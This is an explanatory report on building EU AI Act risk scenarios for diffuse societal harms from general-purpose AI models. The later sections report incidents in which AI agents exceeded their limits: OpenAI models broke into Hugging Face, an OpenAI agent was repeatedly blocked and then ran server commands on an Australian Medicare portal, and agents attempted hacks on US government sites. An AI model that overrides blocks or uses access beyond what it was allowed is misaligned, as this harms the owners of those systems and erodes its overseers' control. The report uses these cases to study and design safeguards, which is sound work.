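# Building scenarios for diffuse societal risks from general-purpose AI

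## What a risk scenario is and when a harm counts as diffuse

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform many different kinds of task competently and be built into other companies' products. Someone drafting a letter, a bank sorting complaints and a hospital summarising patient notes may all rely on the same model, often without knowing it. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer the most capable of these models to assess and reduce their "systemic risks". Part of that work is writing scenarios, which describe situations in which such a risk might turn into harm.

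In the usual risk scenario, an attacker who wants to do damage gets help from a model and works through several steps to cause an event, such as the shutdown of a hospital's computers. Many of the societal harms people fear from AI are instead diffuse, meaning that they add up from many separate uses or interactions and lack a single attacker, a single incident, or both. For example, a chatbot's answers about political parties might lean slightly to one side, though nobody intended it. Each conversation would be trivial, and no one could name the day the harm took place.

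### The AI Act's definition and the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Article 3* page, part of an online edition of the Act, defines systemic risk (point 65) by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that equal or surpass the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model's provider through the firms that build on the model to the end user.

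Two parts of this definition suit diffuse harms fairly well. It includes reach, which turns a tiny effect into a large one, and it lists "society as a whole" alongside the rights of individuals. Point 65 also does not require an attacker, an intention or a single event. The condition about high-impact capabilities is harder to meet, since a modest model might give slanted voting advice as readily as the best one. The Act defines plain "risk" (point 2) as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm, which is easier to apply to a sudden event such as an explosion than to a gradual change.

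Providers can find a method of assessment in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter, "the Code" from here on, deals with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that chapter concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can demonstrate compliance with the Act by adhering to the Code, while other providers must demonstrate it another way. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Meta declined to sign, saying the Code restricts innovation.

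The providers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the new powers: the Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to do so (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

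### From a list of risks to a decision

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the assessment as a series of numbered measures. A signatory goes through all of them at least once before placing a model on the market.

To identify systemic risks (Measure 2.1), the signatory first lists the risks that could stem from the model, decides which of them are systemic, and adds four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The signatory then writes scenarios for each risk on the resulting list (Measure 2.2). In a scenario for cyber offence, for example, a criminal group of modest skill might ask the model to look for a flaw in a hospital's software, have it write the code to exploit the flaw, and then lock the patient records and demand a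 ransom.

Risk modelling (Measure 3.3) builds on the scenarios by specifying the pathways from the model to the harm. For the hospital, an analyst would ask which steps the group cannot do without, what other routes it has, and at which steps the model makes a difference. Many people call this "threat modelling", but the drafters avoided that term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The signatory also gathers background information and tests the model, then uses the results to estimate probability and severity (Measure 3.4). The estimate may take any form, such as a single word like "moderate", a cell in a matrix, a percentage range for probability with a euro range for severity, or a full probability distribution.

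Finally, the signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1), using criteria it must set in advance. These are normally tiers of model capability, which must be measurable and include at least one tier the model has not reached. For the hospital case, a tier might begin where a model can carry out the entire attack without expert help. If tiers do not suit a risk, and the risk is not one of the four that every signatory must assess, the signatory may define other criteria. This exception will matter for diffuse harms. When the signatory compares the risk with its criteria, it includes a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must restrict or withhold the model, or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. It sends the results to the AI Office in a document called the Model Report.

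Everything after Measure 2.2 depends on the scenarios, because analysts are unlikely to model a pathway that nobody wrote down, and even less likely to estimate it. Yet there is almost no guidance on developing them. Measure 2.2 is a single sentence requiring signatories to develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail", for each risk. The glossary defines a systemic risk scenario as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise", which is close to circular. It defines "appropriate" as, in essence, suitable and necessary for the purpose of the assessment. Samwald and colleagues do give figures on other subjects, such as at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation, and 20 business days as an adequate period for most evaluations.

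So a signatory is free to write a scenario without an attacker. Appendix 3.2 requires testers, when drawing out what a model can do, to match at least the skills of the "misuse actors" relevant to the scenario. That requirement was evidently written for scenarios with misusers, although the next line, on matching the context in which people are expected to use the model, fits ordinary use just as well. Appendix 2.2 lets a signatory skip outside evaluation by treating a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The conditions include that the signatory foresees no materially different scenario for the risk in question and that the new model's benchmark scores are no higher than the earlier model's. But a provider that has only written attack scenarios has little to help it notice that a new model, no more capable than the last, is about to reach ten times as many people.

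### What makes a harm diffuse

Who suffers a harm is a separate question from how the harm comes about. On the first question, *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm, using the example of a biased facial recognition system. A person of colour who suffers discrimination because the system misidentifies them has suffered individual harm. The collective harm is the sum of such harms across all the people of colour subject to the system, most of whom are strangers to one another. The societal harm is a setback to the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, which everyone shares, including people the system never scans. On this view, societal harm may include individual and collective harm but is not reducible to them. Similarly, Smuha argues that people who never set foot in a court still have an interest in the integrity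 of the justice system.

Smuha was writing as a lawyer about gaps in legal protection, before general-purpose models were widely used, but the distinction still applies because it concerns interests, not technology. A harm can be societal without being diffuse. For example, a single forger can harm society by releasing a convincing fake recording on the eve of a vote. Whether a harm is diffuse depends on how it arises. Five features tend to occur together in diffuse harms, though each can occur without the others.

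The most important feature of a diffuse harm is that it has many contributors. Smuha compared AI's societal harms with pollution, where a single instance of a practice may be fairly benign but the instances add up to damage. Responsibility is then spread over "many hands", which Smuha found at three levels: the components of one system, the people inside the organisation that uses it, and the network of organisations that all use something similar. With a general-purpose model, this network is very large, and the provider sees only part of it.

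A harm can also be diffuse because its effect on each person is small. Suppose a shopping assistant steers ten million people to offers that cost each of them €2 more than necessary. The total loss is €20 million, but nobody will go to court over €2. Smuha called this the threshold problem. The related knowledge gap problem is that most of the ten million would never find out they had overpaid.

Societal harm also often appears only in the longer term, when other causes have contributed and the link to the model is hard to establish. Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the report must include start and end dates, a chain of events and a root cause analysis. Article 3 of the Act limits serious incidents to four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of obligations that protect fundamental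 rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A gradual lean in lawful political advice has no dates to report and is unlikely to fall under any of the four. Providers that rely on incident reports to reveal harms of this kind may therefore never learn of them.

Often, too, every individual act is lawful. Lund argued in *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, that the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems fall outside EU rules, which concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals. Systemic risk under the AI Act seems to be at least a partial exception, because its definition refers to "society as a whole". Smuha defined harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest, and many innocent acts may not add up to a wrong. Scenario writers don't need to settle that question, because the Act defines systemic risk in terms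 of "negative effects" and does not require them to be wrongful.

The last feature is that the victim is a group or an institution, such as an electorate, a profession or a court system. There may then be no individual with a complaint, and it may not be obvious what counts as damage.

Of these five, only the first is necessary. A harm is not diffuse unless many separate uses or interactions contribute to it, however slow or abstract the harm is. If an attacker plants a flaw that does nothing for two years, the harm is delayed but not diffuse. The forged recording is not diffuse either, even though its victim is an institution.

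### Four cases on a scale

Scenarios differ in whether they contain an attacker and whether they end in an identifiable incident. These two differences give four cases, ordered from easiest to hardest to describe.

A scenario with *one attacker* is the familiar kind. It has a culprit, a motive and a date, as in the ransom demand at the hospital.

With *many small misusers*, many people cause the harm, but each adds little to the total. "Nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, are an example. Thousands of unconnected people each make pictures of someone they know, and together they can make it unsafe for a whole group to have photographs online. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists such apps among the practices that the Act prohibits, with effect from December 2026.

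There is now a real case of *no attacker but one traceable incident*. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own and outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. No human set out to attack anyone, yet investigators have a time, a place and a log to work from. By the definition above this incident was not diffuse, since it involved two models from one company. It would have been diffuse if agents belonging to dozens of firms had reacted to one another and together brought the platform down.

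The chatbot from earlier, whose political answers lean a little to one side, is an example of *neither attacker nor incident*. The table compares the four examples on the five features.

| Example | Contributors | Effect of each act | Delay | Individual acts lawful? | Who or what suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom attack on a hospital | One group | Severe | Hours or days | No | A hospital and its patients |
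| Nudification apps | Thousands of users | Severe for the person pictured | Short | No, the apps are under a ban | Many individuals, and a group |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Two models, one company | One intrusion | Short | No | One company |
| Lean in voting advice | Millions of conversations | Tiny | Until the vote, or longer | Yes | An electorate |

A diffuse harm can still be severe. In the nudification row, for example, each picture can gravely harm the person in it.

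The same topic can fall at different places on this scale. The lean in voting advice could also be the work of one attacker, who publishes thousands of slanted articles in the hope that a provider will train a model on them. Voters would read much the same answers as they would if the lean were unintended, but the scenario would now include an actor with a motive and a plan. The provider could look for traces of the articles in the training data, whereas to find an unintended lean it would have to measure the answers themselves. A provider therefore has to place each pathway on the scale separately, and may well need two quite different scenarios for what looks to voters like one harm.

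## Deciding which diffuse harms need a scenario

A provider writes scenarios only for the risks on its own list, so a diffuse harm left off that list is excluded before anyone has described how it could occur.

### Two routes onto the list

Every signatory's list starts with the four risks defined in Appendix 1.4 of the Code. Harmful manipulation is the closest of these to a diffuse harm, but its definition refers to the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. That wording suggests that someone has a strategy, so a chatbot that favours one side by accident fits the definition badly.

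Everything else has to come from the provider's own search under Measure 2.1. The search starts from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which concern health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society at large. Because these types cover almost anything, Samwald and colleagues added examples that signatories must draw upon when they compile a first, long list of risks. Many of the examples could easily be diffuse, such as risks to democratic processes, critical infrastructure, non-discrimination, economic security and public mental health. A provider therefore cannot justify leaving out elections by saying that nobody thought of them, but it can still consider them and then strike them off the list.

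Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, and for diffuse harms it is a better starting point than a list of attackers. It covers capabilities, tendencies such as discriminatory bias, hallucination and poor reliability, and circumstances such as the number of users, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. The provider must also consider what it has learned from monitoring similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel, which gives outsiders a way to bring a harm to the provider's attention. A recital adds that providers should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks, and adoption may matter more than any test score for a diffuse harm.

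### The filter in Appendix 1.2

The provider then has to decide which risks on the long list are systemic. Appendix 1.2 of the Code lists three essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions in the Act's definition, and six contributing characteristics, which only inform the judgement. The Code does not weight the six or set a minimum number that must be present.

The essential characteristic that is hardest to apply is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes three readings of this phrase. The strictest requires the whole category of risk to be unique to the most advanced models. Hardly any risk would qualify, not even cyber-attacks, because older models can help with those too. The most generous reading requires only that the risk come from something the most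 advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if weaker models can also do it, so nearly every risk would qualify. The middle reading treats a risk as specific if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher with the most advanced models than with less advanced ones.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule but conclude that the reading based on level prevails. It fits the Act's definition of risk and Recital 110, which describes systemic risks as increasing with model capabilities. The generous reading conflicts with the AI Office's guidelines, which treat high-impact capabilities as more than ordinary text or image generation.

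A provider can use the level of risk as its test, but the results are sometimes odd. Suppose that an older model and a new one both wrongly mark down 3% of job applicants from some minority. The new model adds nothing to the level of risk, so by that test the harm is not systemic, even if the two models together screen half the job applications in Europe. Hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact, raises the same difficulty. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the trend matters because the harm becomes less specific to the best models as models improve. Hallucination could then count as systemic only on the argument that the remaining errors are more convincing and so do more damage. Hacker and colleagues also describe a moving target, since a model can cease to be among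 "the most advanced" while people go on using it as before.

Some critics reject this requirement altogether. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group CDT, argues that a model which has crossed the Act's threshold has already shown its potential for high impact, so demanding a further link between each risk and the model's advanced capabilities tests the same thing twice. It also argues that this demand ignores the Act's own statement that systemic risks grow with reach as well as capability. The argument is attractive as policy but harder to sustain as a reading of Article 3, because the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" appear in the definition of the risk itself, and not only in the rules on which models count.

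The other two essential characteristics are a significant impact on the Union market and the ability of that impact to spread at scale along the value chain. Diffuse harms from general-purpose models usually meet the second condition. Whether they meet the first depends on what "market" means. If it means only commerce, a slow loss of trust in elections hardly counts. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading, in which the Union market is a legal order that includes fundamental rights, though they concede that the wording is not conclusive. A cautious scenario writer will therefore name an economic effect where there is one.

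Three of the six contributing characteristics tend to apply to diffuse harms. The risk may grow with the model's reach, compound or cascade into other harms, and be hard to reverse. A fourth, that the risk grows with capability, largely repeats the question of specificity.

The remaining two characteristics seem to count against calling diffuse harms systemic, but not decisively. One is high velocity, meaning that the risk can materialise faster than anyone can respond. An unintended lean may take years to matter, but a provider can update a model for all its users in a day, so the shared error may arrive at once even if the damage builds slowly. The other is asymmetric impact, where a small number of actors or events does disproportionate damage. A diffuse harm has many contributors, almost by definition, but whether its impact is asymmetric depends on whom one counts. Millions of people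 may hold the slanted conversations, but a single company made the training decisions behind them. Both are contributing characteristics, and a risk can lack them and still be systemic.

### Large-scale discrimination as a test case

A frontier model might rank job applicants for thousands of European employers and give people with certain names slightly lower scores. Appendix 1.1 mentions non-discrimination and Appendix 1.3 mentions discriminatory bias, so this risk goes onto the long list without further justification.

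Specificity is the hard part to establish. Hacker and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether more advanced models are more biased. Certain kinds of training can reduce explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations rather than its open statements, seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. CDT pointed to similar research on dialect, in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also show more prejudice against it. Much of this work covers models several generations old, so a provider would have to repeat it on its own models.

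Hacker and colleagues nonetheless conclude that discrimination passes the test, partly because firms use the most advanced models more widely and people trust them more. Wide use is a weak reason because it makes the risk depend on reach, which the definition treats separately. Trust is a more promising reason, since an employer might let only a very capable model reject applicants without a human check. Applicants affected by the same 3% error would then be rejected outright, whereas an older model's error would have moved them down a pile that somebody still read. In this case, greater capability makes the harm more severe, as a test based on the level of risk requires.

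The market condition is easier. Biased hiring prevents workers and jobs from being well matched, and similar bias in credit scoring restricts access to capital. The bias may also spread along the value chain, since every recruitment product built on the model may inherit it, although each firm's instructions and settings can strengthen or weaken it. The table applies the contributing characteristics to the same case.

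| Contributing characteristic | Does the hiring case have it? |
|---|---|
| Grows with capability | Partly. Implicit bias may grow while explicit bias falls, and employers may delegate more. |
| Grows with reach | Yes. Each new employer exposes more applicants to the same error. |
| High velocity | Mixed. One update reaches every employer, but exclusion from work builds up over months. |
| Compounds or cascades | Yes. Someone without a job also finds it harder to get credit or housing. |
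| Hard to reverse | Largely. The provider can retrain the model but cannot give back lost years of work. |
| A few actors cause disproportionate harm | Yes if one counts the provider, no if one counts the employers. |

Large-scale discrimination therefore belongs on the list, though its support is weakest on specificity. The case would be much stronger with evidence that employers give more capable models more power to decide. A provider that removes the risk from the list should be able to say which of the three essential conditions the risk doesn't meet, because a low score on the contributing characteristics is not enough to exclude it.

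### How discrimination left the mandatory list

Discrimination needed none of this argument under the first draft of the Code, which the AI Office published on 14 November 2024 (CSIS, *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), that draft listed large-scale discrimination as a type of systemic risk, alongside offensive cyber risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; and persuasion and manipulation.

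The drafters then split the list in two. A recital in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, refers to "selected systemic risks" and "additional risks for consideration". Accounts differ on when discrimination moved to the lower tier. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre brief by Torchio and Goodger (2025), traces its optional status to the second draft. The drafters' own notes in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, suggest that it moved in that draft. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) wrote there that they had narrowed the selected risks since the second draft to those specific to high-impact capabilities. Non-discrimination was by then only an example under "other types of risks for potential consideration", along with privacy, critical infrastructure and democratic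 processes.

The drafters explained that some of the risks they had considered for the selected list were serious, but that other laws could address them better, namely the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* gives a more political reason, reporting that a participant in a workshop on the draft spoke of easing the requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

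Opponents argued that providers would ignore the optional risks. CDT noted that outside assessors had to examine only the risks a provider had identified, so an omission would go unchallenged. The obligation to set an unacceptable tier of risk, beyond which a provider should hold the model back, also applied only to the selected risks. In a joint letter, CDT (2025) and other civil society groups added that the Code would be a poor template for later technical standards if it mentioned fundamental rights only for information.

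By contrast, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) comments on the third draft argued for a shorter list of selected risks. The company thought that only cyber offence, of the four, was concrete enough to measure and mitigate, and suggested moving the other three to the optional list. It saw no convincing evidence that the performance of the best models played a major role in problems such as misinformation on platforms, and called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. Its view of loss of control looks much weaker now, because sixteen months later two OpenAI models acting on their own broke into Hugging Face's platform. But its complaint about uneven standards of evidence is still persuasive. If the drafters had required the same proof of harm for every candidate, it is far from clear that they would have dropped discrimination rather than another risk.

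The final Code of July 2025 still makes the four risks mandatory and only changes their label from "selected" to "specified", so Torchio and Goodger were too generous in welcoming it for no longer distinguishing between systemic risks. The drafters did strengthen the provider's own search for risks. They replaced the risks "for potential consideration" with types and examples that every signatory must work through, and added public mental health, economic security and concentration of power to the examples. They also added dependence on reach to the contributing characteristics, which the March draft had not included.

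However, the final text is less helpful to scenario writers in one respect, because it drops a requirement set by Oliver and colleagues. They had required at least one scenario for each selected risk, covering the sources of the risk, the pathways to harm, and foreseeable uses as well as misuses. A provider can still follow that rule voluntarily, and for diffuse harms the coverage of ordinary use is worth keeping.

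Hacker and colleagues see the omission of fundamental rights from the specified risks as a significant gap, because it leaves unclear whether providers and the AI Office will pursue risks to those rights at all. Torchio and Goodger want discrimination added to the appendix at the next review, due by 2027.

### Whether other laws catch the rest

The drafters' reason for moving discrimination holds only if other laws cover it well enough, and CDT's review of those laws found gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, meaning finished products, and not to the models inside them. A product can contain a model with systemic risk and still fall outside the Act's high-risk categories. Even when a product is high-risk, its maker has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or through technical information, and these may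 not include a bias deep in someone else's model. The separate duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights covers public authorities but only some private firms.

Other EU digital laws have similar gaps. The DSA requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it covers a model provider only if the provider runs such a service and uses the model in it. The DMA covers only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it does not require them to assess fundamental rights. Data protection authorities decide case by case whether the GDPR applies to a model. CDT is an advocacy group and was writing about a draft of the Code, but most of the gaps it describes are in the other laws, which the final Code did not change.

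In the April 2026 analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, Lund reached a similar view from the perspective of consumer protection and trade. The argument concerns influence that builds up through ordinary, lawful use, so it does not depend on discrimination or any other recognised wrong. It distinguishes effects on the information people receive, on how they interpret it and on what they do. Product safety law can cover psychological harm, but only where it is concrete, immediate and traceable to a product. The DSA requires large platforms to consider risks to elections and public debate, but it sets no threshold at which a gradual, lawful effect obliges anyone to act. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that materially distort behaviour and cause harm, which leaves out the many small nudges that nobody designed to deceive. Lund compares this with early chemicals regulation, which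 dealt with single substances and missed the effect of repeated exposure to many.

This explains well why diffuse harms are missed, but two qualifications matter for providers. First, much of Lund's evidence comes from social media, including a voting experiment on 61 million people, and concerns systems that rank content for each user. Lund acknowledges that language models give broadly similar answers to everyone, so the worry shifts from people living in separate information bubbles to models presenting contested matters as settled. Evidence about feeds therefore can't be assumed to apply to language models. Second, Lund discusses the duties on general-purpose models mainly in a footnote, stating there that these duties do not address behavioural influence on users. But the Code's lists include democratic processes, public mental health and the ability to persuade, so the gap is narrower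 on paper than Lund suggests. How wide it is in practice depends on what providers put on their lists.

A serious reply to all these critics is that duties on a model provider make sense only for harms the provider can influence. The drafters' preference for other laws suggests this argument, although they did not spell it out. In the hiring case, the provider does not choose the employer's cut-off score or decide whether a person reviews the rejections. If it had to answer for such choices, it would probably write long documents about matters it cannot change. Hugging Face had already warned, in its *EU AI Act* comments on the first draft, that an approach confined to the model, without regard to context, might handle well-evidenced risks badly.

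But the reply excludes less than it seems to. The provider can test whether changing only the name on an application changes the score, and can retrain the model if it does. The employer usually cannot retrain it, and CDT pointed out that the third draft did not require providers to tell downstream firms how they had looked for bias. Providers also cannot ignore context under the final Code. Samwald and colleagues wrote in a recital that the assessment should include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the software into which others may integrate the model.

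A provider's influence is better assessed for each pathway to harm than for a whole subject such as discrimination. The provider has reason to write a scenario if changing the model, its documentation or its terms of use would noticeably reduce the harm. If only the employer's conduct matters, the AI Act's rules for employers and product makers are a better way to address it.

### What providers have put on their lists

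The frameworks that leading providers published in 2025 stay close to the four specified risks. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, and kept cyber operations under review. The Code's definition of loss of control already includes automated AI research, since it covers models that create or improve other models. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered similar risks and added harmful manipulation. Neither company set a threshold for discrimination or for harm to democratic processes or economic security.

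These documents show where the companies concentrate their effort, but they do not establish which risks the companies have identified under the Code, because the reasoning behind each list goes to the AI Office in the Model Report and the public sees at most a summary. The signatories' joint discussions seem to follow the same pattern. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the Commission's taskforce of signatories devoted its third meeting to forecasting dangerous capabilities and to manipulation.

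OpenAI is the most explicit about why it leaves some risks off its list. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company tracks a capability most closely only if the possible harm meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and tests that closely track the relevant capability must exist or be possible to build. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost without frontier AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved persuasion, which it had tracked under an earlier version, out of the framework and into its rules on model behaviour and use.

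The word "or" in the fifth criterion means that a harm that builds up over ten years still qualifies if no feasible measure could remedy it. The criterion does exclude slow harms that someone could in principle put right. Most diffuse harms look remediable to the provider, which can always correct the model, but not to the people affected. Hacker and colleagues argue that updating a model cannot undo the effects of systematic exclusion, and on that view large-scale discrimination is at least partly irremediable. It would still have to qualify as "net new", which is difficult because employers have long been able to cause the same harm without AI.

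The criteria are reasonable for a company deciding where to concentrate its strongest safeguards. But they are much narrower than the Code's filter, which treats speed and irreversibility as contributing factors and sets no minimum for deaths or financial losses. A signatory that used the criteria to compile its list under Measure 2.1 would remove most diffuse harms before applying the Code's filter.

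## Trying the actor-and-pathway format first

A provider that has identified a diffuse harm can try the actor-and-pathway format before inventing a new kind of scenario. Security teams already know how to write these scenarios and have tests and safeguards to go with them. Trying the format first takes little effort, and a writer who notes where it fails to fit the harm will know what a replacement has to supply.

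### The six parts and their uses

The format has six parts: an actor, a motive, access to the model, a step the model makes easier, a target and a harmful event. In the ransom attack on a hospital, the actor is a criminal group of modest skill and the motive is money. The group has access through an ordinary paid account. The model makes it easier to find a flaw in the hospital's software, which the group would struggle to do alone. The target is the patient record system, and the harmful event is that doctors can no longer open the records.

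Analysts use each of these parts in the rest of the assessment. They test the step that becomes easier by giving the model software with known flaws and counting how many it finds. How hard they push in that test depends on the actor, since a small gang might rephrase a refused request a few times while an intelligence agency would keep trying for months. They use the actor's access to identify possible safeguards, such as identity checks and account monitoring, and the target and event to estimate severity.

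METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for companies that want to follow the Code, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). In one of its four cyber scenarios, an AI system surveys a power grid's networks, finds weaknesses and attacks several substations at once, and large cities lose power for more than a week. The matching risk tier begins where a model can solve, half the time, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing a model above that tier, the developer has to check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced cyber capabilities, monitor for criminal use and train the model to refuse harmful requests. The scenario is thus tied fairly directly to a test, and the test to safeguards.

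The line from the story to a probability is weaker. METR warned that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto real-world harm, and put no probabilities on the steps. Samwald and colleagues list formats in which a signatory may express an estimate, but no method for combining the steps of a pathway. The usual method is to multiply conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

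P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(flaw found, given an attempt) × P(entry, given a flaw) × P(records locked, given entry)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the group has a 50% chance of trying this year. If it does, it has a 30% chance of finding a usable flaw, then a 20% chance of reaching the records unnoticed, and then a 50% chance of locking them. Multiplying these gives a 1.5% chance that the records are locked. If the group would have had only a 10% chance of finding a flaw without the model, the total would have been 0.5%, so the model adds one percentage point. A safeguard that denies help to half of such groups would lower the average chance of finding a flaw to 20%, and the total to 1%. An analyst can therefore estimate how much the safeguard reduces the risk, in this case by half a percentage point.

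This arithmetic can mislead even for attacks. The steps are rarely independent, because a group good enough to find the flaw is also more likely to stay unnoticed. An analyst can also make an attack look less likely simply by describing it in more detail, since five steps with an 80% chance each give about 33%, while ten give about 11%. The lower figure is correct only if failure at any step ends the attack, but real attackers try again or find another route.

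### A breach without an attacker

The actor in a pathway need not be human or intend harm. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese described how an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, the country's universal healthcare system. OpenAI's research team had set the agent, an internal model, to research public spending on medicine. It met repeated blocks and tried other ways of getting the information, which led to the breach.

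Documents tabled in parliament describe the agent's steps. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then moved on to the Medicare portal. There it found that, without logging in, it could run commands on the server by typing them into the page where the public requests statistics. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. All this happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June 2026.

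The incident fills every part of the format. The actor is the agent, which had a task to complete in place of a motive and had access through its internet connection. Its abilities made the flaw easier to find, the target was the portal, and the event can be dated almost to the hour. At the press conference, a journalist asked whether a state actor was behind the breach, as anyone trained on attack scenarios would. The account of OpenAI's task, the blocks and the agent's attempts to get round them explains the breach without a state actor.

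A developer can also turn the pathway into a test by building a closed copy of such a website, giving an agent an innocent research task, blocking the legitimate route and counting how often the agent forces another. Two of the usual safeguards would not have helped in this case: identity checks, because the user was OpenAI's own research team, and refusals, because there was no harmful request to refuse. The pathway instead suggests limiting what an agent may do once a website has turned it away, and supervising it while it works. On supervision, the security researcher Ax Sharma argues in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) that if OpenAI could not see its own agent doing this in real time, other organisations should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions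 of agent runs, and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September.

The severity was low. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor", because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. The severity matters less to a scenario writer than the order of the steps, which could have been the same on a portal that held patient records.

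One agent's behaviour on one portal is not a diffuse harm, but similar behaviour by many agents could become one. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in new model misbehavior disclosure* that Transluce, an AI evaluator and research lab, searched the open web for other cases. It found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to carry out a rudimentary hack on a US Department of Education website. It also found activity aimed at other federal agencies and at websites of five states, though it could not clearly attribute some of this activity to OpenAI. In Transluce's words, the models were "using sites in unintended ways and sometimes violating explicit usage policies". An office that runs a public database might receive thousands of such visits, none of them worth reporting, and eventually close the data to everyone.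 The public would then lose access, but the scenario would have no particular agent or company to name as the actor.

### Filling in the parts for a diffuse harm

The chatbot whose political answers lean slightly to one side is a harder test of the format. Access is the easiest part to fill in, and it matters more than in the hospital case. Everyone who asks about a party has access by design, without having to get past a safeguard. The writer should record how many people ask, through which products and how often.

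The part of the format that describes the step the model makes easier can be adapted. The model does help the voter with an ordinary task, such as comparing two parties on pensions, but the harm comes from a small change in the content of that help. So the writer has to replace "what can someone now do that they couldn't do before?" with "what do people now receive that differs from what they would otherwise have received?" This is still testable, because a tester can ask the model matching questions about different parties and compare the answers.

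The idea of a target also has to be stretched, because the electorate suffers the harm but nobody chose it. In an attack scenario, the choice of target is informative, because a gang that wants money will prefer a hospital that can pay and cannot wait. When nobody chooses a target, the writer has to work out who is affected from how people use the chatbot. Voters who rely on it for most of their political information matter more to the scenario than those who ask it once and then read several newspapers.

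No one fits the role of actor. The provider trained the model, another company put it into a news app and wrote its instructions, and the voter typed the question, but none of them was trying to shift a vote. The provider can correct the lean, but being able to prevent a harm is different from carrying out a plan, and a scenario that treats the provider as an attacker will make its employees stop reading.

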